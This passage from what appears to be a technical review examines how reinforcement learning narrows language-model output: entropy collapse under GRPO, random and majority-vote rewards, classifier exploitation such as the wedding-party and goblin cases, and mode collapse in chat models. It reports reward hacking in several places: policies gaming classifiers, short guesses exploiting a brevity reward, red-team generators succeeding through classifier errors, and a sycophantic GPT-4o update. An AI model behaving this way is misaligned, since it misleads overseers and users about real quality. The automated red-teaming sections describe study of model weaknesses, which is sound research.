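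Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy writes "so" with probability 0.8 and "wait" with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If "so" always leads to a correct answer and "wait" never does, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. Adding a tenth of each advantage to its logit lowers the entropy to 0.48. If instead only "wait" leads to a correct answer, the advantages are −0.2 and 0.8, and the same step raises the entropy to 0.52. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise entropy if the policy's unlikely choices are the ones that lead to correct answers.

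In practice that is uncommon. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. A likely reason is that a pretrained model's most probable token is usually a reasonable one. According to a blog post on the paper, the experiments covered eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

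Two later tests of the rule used different inputs and got different results. Yu and colleagues measured how the logits changed between 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a typical error of about 13% in its size. When the logit change is measured this way, the rule follows almost directly from calculus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead predicted the logit change from the advantages, assuming plain gradient steps, and found only weak correlations. *Revisiting Entropy* suggests that the optimisers used in practice may break the link between advantages and logit changes. The account of how a given logit change affects entropy is therefore solid, but advantages alone are a much less reliable guide to what the next step will do.

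### Which tokens drive the fall

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, split each update into tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, token entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. In those first steps, the entropy-lowering tokens far outweighed the others. Entropy fell almost identically whether the policy took eight updates per batch or only one. With one update per batch, the policy being updated is the same one that generated the responses, so PPO's limit on probability changes never takes effect. Entropy can therefore collapse without that limit. Their method, OPEFO, rescales the two sets of tokens so that their effects on entropy roughly cancel.

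Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive the boundary between "likely" and "unlikely" tokens, which depends on the distribution at each position.

| Sampled token | Output better than average | Output worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. Luo and colleagues argue that reinforcing a successful output lowers entropy because most of its tokens are likely ones, which the policy samples more often. But another of their results shows that frequency alone isn't enough. In the example above, reinforcing "wait" once raises entropy four times as much as reinforcing "so" lowers it, but the policy writes "so" four times as often. The two effects would therefore cancel exactly if advantages were unrelated to token probabilities, and the same is true for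 every distribution. Entropy falls systematically only because advantages and token probabilities are correlated.

Because so much cancels, the remaining imbalance can be small. Luo and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that for long outputs and large batches, slightly increasing the weight of unlikely tokens in successful outputs is enough to make entropy rise. Without such an intervention, the fall in entropy leads to further falls, because a more predictable policy samples fewer of the unlikely tokens that could restore entropy.

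Entropy doesn't always fall. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes a case, in models trained as agents, where every sampled output loses probability, including the correct ones. This happens when the outputs are so similar that updates to one affect the rest, and the failures dominate the gradient. The lost probability goes to outputs that the policy did not sample, which can make the policy less predictable.

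### Does better performance use up entropy?

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to their runs,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where R is performance on a test, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. At zero entropy the curve reaches b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling. They conclude that the policy trades entropy for performance and stops improving when it runs out.

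For the low entropies typical of these models, e^H is close to 1 + H, so the curve is nearly a straight line. If a run starts at 0.3 nats and loses 73% of its entropy, the formula implies 76% of the total gain, the same figure as in the blog post. The close fit shows that the two quantities moved together in runs where nobody intervened, but it doesn't show that the loss of entropy caused the gain. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the curve, but only for a learning rate that decays on a particular exponential schedule and a final policy with a perfect average reward.

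Intervening on entropy is a better test. Cui and colleagues designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that limit updates from the tokens with the largest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of instructions for running their code, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. The ceiling therefore comes from the unmodified training method, not the model.

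Yu and colleagues found no such consistent advantage. In their 3B runs, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the best average accuracy, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but averaged 23.4%, barely above the untrained model's 23.1%. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average. They conclude that higher entropy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better results. These rankings are fragile because each method was run once, and one problem on one of the five tests shifts the average by about 0.7 points. Still, the accurate runs with very little entropy, noted earlier, are hard to reconcile with a general law that entropy determines performance.

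A policy can also keep the wrong kind of entropy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO gradually removed low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can open a new line of reasoning. Adding a general entropy bonus raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" instead of restoring these uses, and performance collapsed sooner than without the bonus. We would expect this from the calculation above, since the bonus adds randomness without regard to which tokens are harmless.

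### Noise as a tie-breaker

Reward noise that averages to zero leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does affect the updates. If eight outputs are equally good and a deterministic reward gives each of them 0.5, GRPO makes no change. If noise raises four of the scores by 0.01 and lowers the other four by 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1 and −1. A checker that marked four answers right and four wrong would produce the same advantages, so GRPO responds to the noise as strongly as to a difference between right and wrong.

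The division also magnifies the tiny gaps between a learned reward model's scores for equally good outputs, and each gap always favors the same output. Suppose each update moves the log odds of two outputs by 0.05. After 100 updates in the same direction, even odds become 148 to 1. If noise picks the direction each time, the updates mostly cancel and the odds typically end up around 1.6 to 1. Determinism thus lets a small, arbitrary preference accumulate over the updates, though it doesn't change the optimum. When the scores tie exactly, the comparison reverses, because a deterministic reward creates no preference while noise makes the odds drift randomly.

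### Training on random rewards

The extreme case is a reward that contains nothing but noise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin. Every policy has the same expected reward under this scheme, so the objective favours nothing. Accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. They compared several other rewards:

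| Output earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70% led to similar gains, though at different speeds. A probability of exactly zero produced no change, because all responses in a group received the same reward and their advantages were therefore zero.

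The policy also became narrower. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, which the model wrote without being able to run it. After training on any of the uninformative or wrong rewards, about 90% or more did. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without were right 28.0% of the time, so Shao and colleagues thought that training had brought out a useful habit from pretraining. This explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If those two success rates had stayed the same, always using code would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Something else must have improved, perhaps formatting or the rate of careless mistakes.

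With a random reward, the expected advantage of every output is zero, so plain gradient steps should not favour any direction. Shao and colleagues left the cause of the drift that still occurs open in June 2025, but in a revised version of February 2026 they attributed it to PPO's limit on probability changes, which GRPO shares. Raising a token's logit by 0.25 takes a probability of 0.10 to 0.125, a 25% increase that exceeds the usual 20% limit, but takes a probability of 0.90 only to 0.92. The limit therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so behaviours that were already common become more common even when rewards are random. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also analyse random rewards in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, and find that the limit on increases lowers entropy while the limit on decreases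 raises it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists two rival explanations. One is that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation, from work that includes *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and the outcome depends on how strong the model already is. In this account, random rewards can also help some models outside the Qwen family. In the original experiments, though, Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing or got worse. On AIME 2025, a test written after the models' training cutoff, the rewards other than correctness changed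 Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. The increase in code is more relevant to output variety than the disputed gain in accuracy, because the objective can't have caused the increase. Every output had the same expected reward, so the updates must have narrowed the outputs, and they did so without a deterministic reward.

### When agreement is the reward

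For the majority-vote reward in the table, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model and used the most common one as a fixed label throughout training. This is an ordinary deterministic reward, except that some labels are wrong. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead updates the majority answer from the policy's own samples during training, and each output earns 1 if it matches the current majority. The reward then depends on what the policy samples, so the earlier argument about fixed scores no longer applies.

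Rewarding agreement between samples gives the policy a direct incentive to be predictable. Suppose an output's reward is the share of other samples with the same answer. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the expected reward is Σpᵢ², which is highest when the policy always gives one answer, no matter which. This reverses the incentive created by the reward of 1 − Σpᵢ², which made a fair die optimal.

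Early in training, rewarding the most common answer often helps because that answer is often right. Even a wrong majority can do little harm at first, which *TRUER* (2026) describes as a "lucky hit" effect. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and eight samples give 12, 12, 15, 7, 9, 20, 3 and 30. The vote picks 12, which is wrong, but the five other wrong answers correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right. If the policy later gives 12 six times, 15 once and 7 once, only one of the eight rewards is right. The spread of the wrong answers limits the harm at first, but training removes that spread.

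*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. False majorities are much more frequent on hard problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that majorities change often only in a brief early phase. In one run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correct answer was still winning on over 31% of problems during that phase, but once the changes subsided, a wrong label could no longer be corrected. Under GRPO, a unanimous mistake is also as stable as a unanimous success, since the rewards tie in both cases. It is still unclear how to tell in advance which majorities are reliable, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)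 notes the lack of a formal theory.

The collapse can spread across problems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that models trained on majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated sharply. Eventually they gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and even across batches, which guarantees agreement without any reasoning. At its best checkpoint, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 59.6% on MATH-500 with majority votes, up from 46.9% before training but below the 68.3% it reached with correct labels.

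Ye and colleagues avoided the collapse by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning and formatting changed. Their model reached 67.3%, although its reward still came from agreement. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded score and added extra answers from pairwise comparisons, so excluding the answer tokens may not fully explain the result. But the graded score still increases with agreement, which suggests that rewarding agreement leads to collapse most easily when the policy can raise the reward by changing the answer tokens directly.

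## What kind of text does a classifier reward favour?

A classifier gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. A policy that maximises this score can learn to write whatever makes the classifier most confident. The wedding-party policy is the best-known example, though the account of it comes from one person's recollection.

### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* approximately retells a story its author heard from Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, a team there accidentally trained a GPT model for too long on a positive-sentiment score. Whatever story opening the model received, its completion ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The team used only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano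 knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The post gives no samples, counts or training settings.

The documented experiment is by Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano. They also rewarded positive sentiment and took their prompts from fiction, so the wedding policy may come from the same line of work. But their published samples from training without a KL penalty contain gibberish instead of weddings. The two results are compatible, because repeated words are so unlikely under the reference model that even a weak penalty could make a fluent wedding scene the better choice. When Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, policies further from the reference model scored higher and wrote less natural text.

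Christiano's explanation, in the discussion under the post, was that the reward depended on the completion's sentiment, and the weak predictor that measured it was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would therefore score highest however the story began. He contrasted this with text-davinci-002, whose stock answers vary with the prompt because its training rewarded completions that addressed the user's request.

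In Ziegler and colleagues' setup, the same continuation could score highest after every prompt. Their classifier scored the prompt and continuation together, but the policy controlled only the continuation. If the two parts contribute roughly independently to the log odds, a gloomy prompt lowers the score of every continuation equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The post also suggests that different prompts might first lead to different stock endings, which merge into one as optimisation continues. The section break might also be a simple form of power-seeking, since it frees the rest of the text from the constraints of the story so far. A commenter doubted this because training of this kind rewards each completion separately, so the policy isn't trained to value anything after the completion ends. A simpler explanation is enough, because the break and the wedding fell within one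 completion. A policy that gains reward by moving to contexts where almost any continuation scores well will sometimes reach them most easily through a section break.

### Probabilities and log odds

Developers can turn a classifier's output into a reward in several ways. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives one story a 0.99 probability of being positive and another 0.999. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the optimal policy raises the second story's odds relative to the first, calculated using the ratio rule at β = 0.1.

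| Reward | First story | Second story | Gap | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1.09 |
| log p | −0.010 | −0.001 | 0.009 | 1.09 |
| −log(1 − p) | 4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 | about 10 billion |
| Log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 4.60 | 6.91 | 2.31 | about 10 billion |

With the log-odds reward, the tilted distribution multiplies each text's reference probability by the classifier's odds raised to the power 1/β. The two stories have odds of 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, which differ by a factor of about ten, and β = 0.1 raises that factor to the tenth power. A reward of log p with β = 1 instead multiplies the reference probability by p, which is the same as sampling from the reference model and keeping each text with probability p. The two stories would then be kept at almost the same rate, 0.99 and 0.999.

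Without a KL penalty, the last four rewards have the same best output, because each rises whenever p does. Which one is used still affects the updates. Suppose GRPO samples three stories with p = 0.999, 0.99 and 0.5. If the reward is p, the advantages of the first two are 0.73 and 0.69, so training reinforces them almost equally. If the reward is the log odds, their advantages are 1.07 and 0.27.

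A factor of ten billion would be easier to defend if the second story were far happier than the first. But a classifier trained on two labels learns whether a text is positive, and its probability expresses its confidence in that label. "The kettle works well and I would buy it again" is mild praise, but it is clearly positive. A scene in which a father and daughter make peace after twenty years may be far happier, but it also contains tears and old quarrels, which could lower the classifier's confidence. A wedding party, with plenty of positive words and few negative ones, could therefore score higher. The reward depends on the classifier's confidence, which can differ from the strength of the property in the text. The difference may be especially large in fiction if the classifier learned from product reviews, as in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues.

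Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifier with human judgement by training one policy on the classifier's score and another on a reward model fitted to 5,000 human comparisons of sentiment. Human labellers preferred the second policy's continuations 77% of the time, so the text the classifier favoured was often not what people judged best. The researchers reported no error bars because they had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs.

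### Question generators trained on a classifier

Automated red teaming provides better measurements of lost variety. Developers train one language model to write questions that make a second model misbehave, so that they can fix the faults before release. The first model is of little use if it keeps targeting the same weakness, however often it succeeds.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a generator to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier estimated the probability p that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the generator received −log(1 − p) as its reward, or −3 if its output contained no question mark. They expected training to collapse onto one high-reward question, so they added a KL penalty and tried three weights for it. Before training, the generator's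 questions led to offensive replies 3.7% of the time. At the weakest penalty, the rate exceeded 40%, but 78% of the questions shared one distinctive word. At the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human testers had written.

The penalty weight α was 0.3 and 0.4 for these two results. The loss multiplied the penalty by α and the reward part by 1 − α, so the effective β is α/(1 − α), or about 0.43 and 0.67 if both parts use the same units. Suppose the classifier scores the reply to one question at 0.99 and the reply to another at 0.9. Under this form of reward, the optimal policy raises the odds of the first question over the second by a factor of 32 at the stronger penalty and 215 at the weaker one. If the reward were the probability itself, the factors would be 1.14 and 1.23.

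The chatbot sampled its replies, so this collapse happened without a deterministic reward. The logarithm also makes the reward favour questions that occasionally produce a reply the classifier is nearly certain about. A question whose replies always score 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3. A question whose replies score 0.999 half the time and 0.1 otherwise gets 3.5 on average, although its average score is only 0.55.

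*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the approach with smaller models and three times the reward, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by three. Its measure of repetition, Self-BLEU, counts word sequences that the questions have in common. The outcome depended on the model from which reinforcement learning started:

| Starting model | Self-BLEU before and after | Offensive replies before and after |
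|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on successful zero-shot questions | 45.0 → 38.8 | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on successful few-shot questions | 51.0 → 59.5 | 42.1% → 68.9% |

The generator that gained much more reward became more repetitive, while the one that gained almost none became less repetitive. Two runs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a policy loses variety by finding and exploiting a pattern that earns reward, rather than from training itself.

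A yes-or-no verdict removes the differences in confidence that let one question dominate. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used such a verdict as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter generator trained with GRPO and a very small KL weight of 0.005. The target model was also learning to resist, but it always gave its most likely reply, so the reward was deterministic between updates to the target. Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between eight prompts written for the same test case. After 24 updates, three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variety, while success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

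Variety fell unevenly. In one run it rose to 141% of its starting value after the first update, and in another to 166% after the second. One run also recovered from 66% to 83% before falling again. Early success may have led the generator to write kinds of prompt that it rarely wrote before training.

The final loss of variety is hard to interpret as mode collapse. Only about 4% of the prompts succeeded in the first few updates, so a generator that stopped writing failures could become less varied even if it kept all its successful prompts in their original proportions. The experiment had no comparison group with a different reward, and Tava decided to end training after seeing that variety had fallen. Still, the generator trained with the yes-or-no reward remained far more varied than one that used a single theme for nearly everything.

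### What a reward for novelty changed

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, attributed the repetition to two problems with the usual objective: maximising success leads to a deterministic policy, and nothing in the reward encourages new questions. They added an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards, which compare each question's wording and meaning with those of all earlier questions. A question earns less reward as the generator repeats it, so the total reward for a given output is no longer fixed.

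Their generator was a small GPT-2 model, and they ran each method with three random seeds. When continuing film reviews, the new method found about as many effective test cases as ordinary training, and its cases were more varied. When writing instructions for a chatbot, its cases were again more varied, and it also found a greater number of effective ones, presumably because exploration helped it discover them.

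They also tested simpler remedies. A higher KL weight increased variety but reduced success, and no weight matched the new method on both measures. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as high as 2.0 helped less than the novelty rewards did. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but didn't reduce repeated wording. A policy can become more random by switching among a few old questions without producing any new ones.

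The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they rewarded the generator for low word overlap and for distance in meaning, then measured variety in similar ways. But rewarding only new wording also increased variety of meaning, which suggests that the generator did more than exploit the measure.

In a further test, the novelty reward produced a more varied set of prompts, but some succeeded only because of the classifier's mistakes. Hong and colleagues aimed the generator at a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, and found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier marked as toxic. In one example, the chatbot politely explains that a career in medicine isn't realistic for a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Another reply, which says only that a question about a cook doesn't make sense, received 88%.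 These replies are odd and a little condescending, but few readers would call them toxic.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A recent case is milder than the wedding parties and much better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage playful language in a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's audit found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

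Christiano explained the weddings by a reward that hardly depended on the prompt. The goblin reward did depend on it, because OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between contexts, and suggests that later training made it worse by reusing the model's own outputs as examples. A preference can therefore spread beyond the prompts on which the developer rewards it, much as *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggested, though here only a word spread, in otherwise ordinary answers. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too.

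### One look for every picture

Image generators show a similar loss of variety when developers train them on a reward model that scores finished images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference mode collapse. The model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as ones with similar faces, a glossy finish or too much light.

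Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. In one example, the generator produced an oily, heavily rendered picture from a prompt for minimalism, and the reward model rated it high although a person rated it low. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, the reward model's score dropped. They trained a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt, and report that generators trained with this correction produced images that were more varied and closer to human preferences.

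Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly specify different identities, styles, layouts and tones. It measures whether the generator can still produce variety on request, the ability the wedding policy had lost. It is a weaker test of whether ten pictures for the same prompt would differ.

In *DiverseGRPO*, also presented at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, Liu, Huang and colleagues blame the loss of variety on scoring each image separately, which pushes the generator toward a few high-reward kinds of picture. Their method groups the images sampled for one caption by similarity and uses the size of each group to reward unusual images. It also applies a stronger penalty during the early steps of noise removal, which they consider most important for variety. Together the two changes increased variety of meaning by 13% to 18% at the same quality, though that figure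 doesn't separate their effects.

Scoring images separately explains why a single kind of image can take over, and a bias toward gloss explains why that kind is glossy instead of, say, grainy. If the bias were removed, each image would still have a fixed score, and some other kind of image would have the highest one.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's measured reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

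Text quality and variety can decline together. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reproduces samples from an OpenAI summariser that was over-optimised against a reward model trained on human feedback. The summaries all follow the same template and repeat misspellings such as "postponees". Probably no labeller wanted the misspelling, but once it was part of the highest-scoring template, further training led the model to repeat it.

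*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same rise and fall without a learned reward model. The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and another for a short response. Both rewards measured what they were supposed to, but a short guess reliably earns the brevity point, while the correctness point requires successful reasoning. In one example, a model reduced its answer to eight tokens and got it wrong. After training on the sum of the two rewards, Qwen3-4B had a 0.220 probability of getting at least one of four answers right. The probability was 0.581 when only correct answers could earn the brevity point.

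The simplified model has three actions. Guessing always earns the brevity point and is correct 10% of the time, for an average reward of 1.10. Careful reasoning is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01. The third action earns nothing. The policy starts out reasoning 45% of the time, guessing 5% of the time and taking the third action 50% of the time. Under the exact average update, the probability of reasoning rises at first because it starts out higher than that of guessing, just as the policy of Mei, Xiao and colleagues first moved toward a second-best option. Guessing then overtakes reasoning because its average reward is 0.09 higher, and the policy eventually guesses every time. True quality therefore rises and then falls, even though the objective never changes.

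Lowering the weight on brevity delayed but did not prevent the collapse in their experiments, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a comparable imbalance in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. Metrics had looked healthy during training, but the model began to endorse almost anything users said, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

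### Would an accurate score still narrow the output?

The wedding story involves two failures that can occur separately. A flawed score makes the favoured output bad, and hard optimisation makes the model produce little else. The goblins and the supposedly toxic replies came from flawed scores, but the outputs remained fairly varied. Conversely, a red-team generator could ask about the same real weakness every time. The classifier would score each reply correctly, but the test would miss every other weakness.

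Better scores can fix the first failure. Whether they fix the second depends on what they measure. Suppose a score equals readers' true average rating of how happy a story is. Stories about a wedding score 9.0, a reunion 8.9 and the birth of a child 8.8, and the three are equally likely under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 0.01, more than 99.99% of its stories are about weddings, even though the score is accurate and hardly any reader would notice a difference of a tenth of a point.

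An accurate yes-or-no score for whether a story is happy would be the same for all three stories. The optimum would then keep their original proportions, although training updates could still narrow the distribution along the way. A classifier close to this ideal gives every clearly happy story a probability near 1, so the differences between those probabilities are negligible. But the log odds need not get closer together, because 0.9999 and 0.99999 are about as far apart in log odds as 0.99 and 0.999. With a log-odds reward, even an excellent classifier can favour one of two plainly happy stories over the other by a factor of ten billion.

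## Do preference-trained chat models lose variety, and is reinforcement learning the cause?

To build a chat model, developers usually pretrain a base model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then optimise it for people's preferences. The last stage can use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same KL-penalised objective but learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones. A model could lose variety at any of these stages. The best-known early report of a chat model losing variety attributed the loss to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had apparently not used reinforcement learning on that model.

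### text-davinci-002 and its favourite number

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The fine-tuned text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more probability than any other number. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, rewording the prompt often changed the top number, but it was usually 97, 33 or 42 and typically had a probability between 10% and 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread. The two models' rankings of the numbers seemed mostly unrelated, so fine-tuning had done more than sharpen the base model's preferences.

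Janus also edited text-davinci-002's reply to the question of whether bugs are real and let the model continue from the edit. The continuation usually fitted the new words and then returned to nearly the same ending. In one case Janus inserted a sentence of odd philosophy, and the closing sentence still matched the original word for word. In another test, the model continued a story about a lawyer working for a chatbot, and the narrator kept walking out after a few lines. Janus doubted that OpenAI's training examples included anything like this story, so memorisation seemed an unlikely explanation.

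Janus attributed these observations to RLHF and discussed this with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Then several sources said that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. The observations remain valid and suggest that a model can become very narrow without reinforcement learning. They don't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, since the over-optimised summariser in the same post was trained with a reward model.

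### The comparison with text-davinci-003

OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares it with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, two from Janus and two new ones, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher. The researchers concluded that collapse was more common in the supervised model, text-davinci-002, than in the RLHF model.

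The test was small, and half of it was unlikely to find a collapse because the two new prompts imitated a Python session and a shell command. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers when it simulated a Python interpreter. The researchers also tried the lawyer story on davinci, and someone left in six of the first ten continuations. That ending is therefore weaker evidence about fine-tuning, though they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

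They attributed their result to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy's entropy close to the reference model's as long as the divergence is small. But a penalty of ordinary strength still allows the policy to strongly favour one number. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of the 101 numbers, and the reward for 97 is half a point higher than for the rest. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers 97 about 60% of the time.

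The researchers added a note to their post after OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after RLHF. They accepted this as a case in which RLHF lowers entropy, but still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning.

Gwern objected that they were measuring the wrong thing. The wedding-party model might have had ordinary token entropy, because stories can unfold in many unpredictable ways and still end at the same wedding. He also reported that text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse when he asked for Japanese waka, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics, and he considered the base model davinci more varied than either. He suggested comparing the meanings of whole outputs. One of the researchers replied that he had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings, which represent a text's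 meaning as a list of numbers, but similar completions had ended up far apart.

The objection matters for stories and poems but hardly affects the random numbers, since each of those answers is a single token and its entropy is exactly the variety in question. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in both wording and meaning on creative-writing prompts. A score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one fully trained model, while the average distance in meaning between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

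### Does imitating good samples preserve variety?

Researchers on the same forum disagreed about what text-davinci-002 implied. One side argued that reinforcement learning pushes a model to eliminate any variation that affects its score, whereas training it to imitate highly rated text still pushes it to match a whole distribution. The other side replied that text-davinci-002 was the closest real example of such imitation, and that its outputs had lost so much variety that people wrongly blamed RLHF. A defender of the first view then suggested that fine-tuning a model on its own rated outputs might amount to reinforcement learning. His opponent saw no reason to think so and suspected that too much fine-tuning had caused the loss of variety.

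The suggestion is partly right. Suppose a developer samples outputs from a model, keeps those that raters approve of, and trains the model to make them more likely. The first update is the same as a REINFORCE update with a 0-or-1 reward and no baseline. If the model learns to imitate the approved samples perfectly, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by its approval rate, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

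If two answers start out equally likely and have approval rates of 70% and 60%, the better answer has 54% of their combined probability after one round. If the developer repeats the procedure with samples from each new model, that share rises to 82% after 10 rounds and above 99.9% after 50. One round of imitation therefore preserves most of the variety, but repeating it many times approaches pure maximisation. OpenAI published too little about text-davinci-002 to determine which case it resembles.

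Too much supervised fine-tuning can also reduce a model's variety, even without ratings. If each training prompt has one example answer, training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints from supervised training alone. A moderately trained checkpoint had a training loss of 0.111 and a token entropy of 0.184, while an over-trained one had a loss of 0.002 and an entropy of 0.024. The over-trained checkpoint was slightly more accurate on a single attempt, 15.8% against 15.2%, but gained less from repeated attempts.

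Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not necessarily reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models' outputs with a known target distribution and finds that they can be either less or more varied than the target. Fine-tuning could move the outputs closer to the target in both cases. Whether SFT reduces the variety of a model's outputs therefore depends heavily on how varied the training examples are and how long training lasts.

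### Which stage removes the variety?

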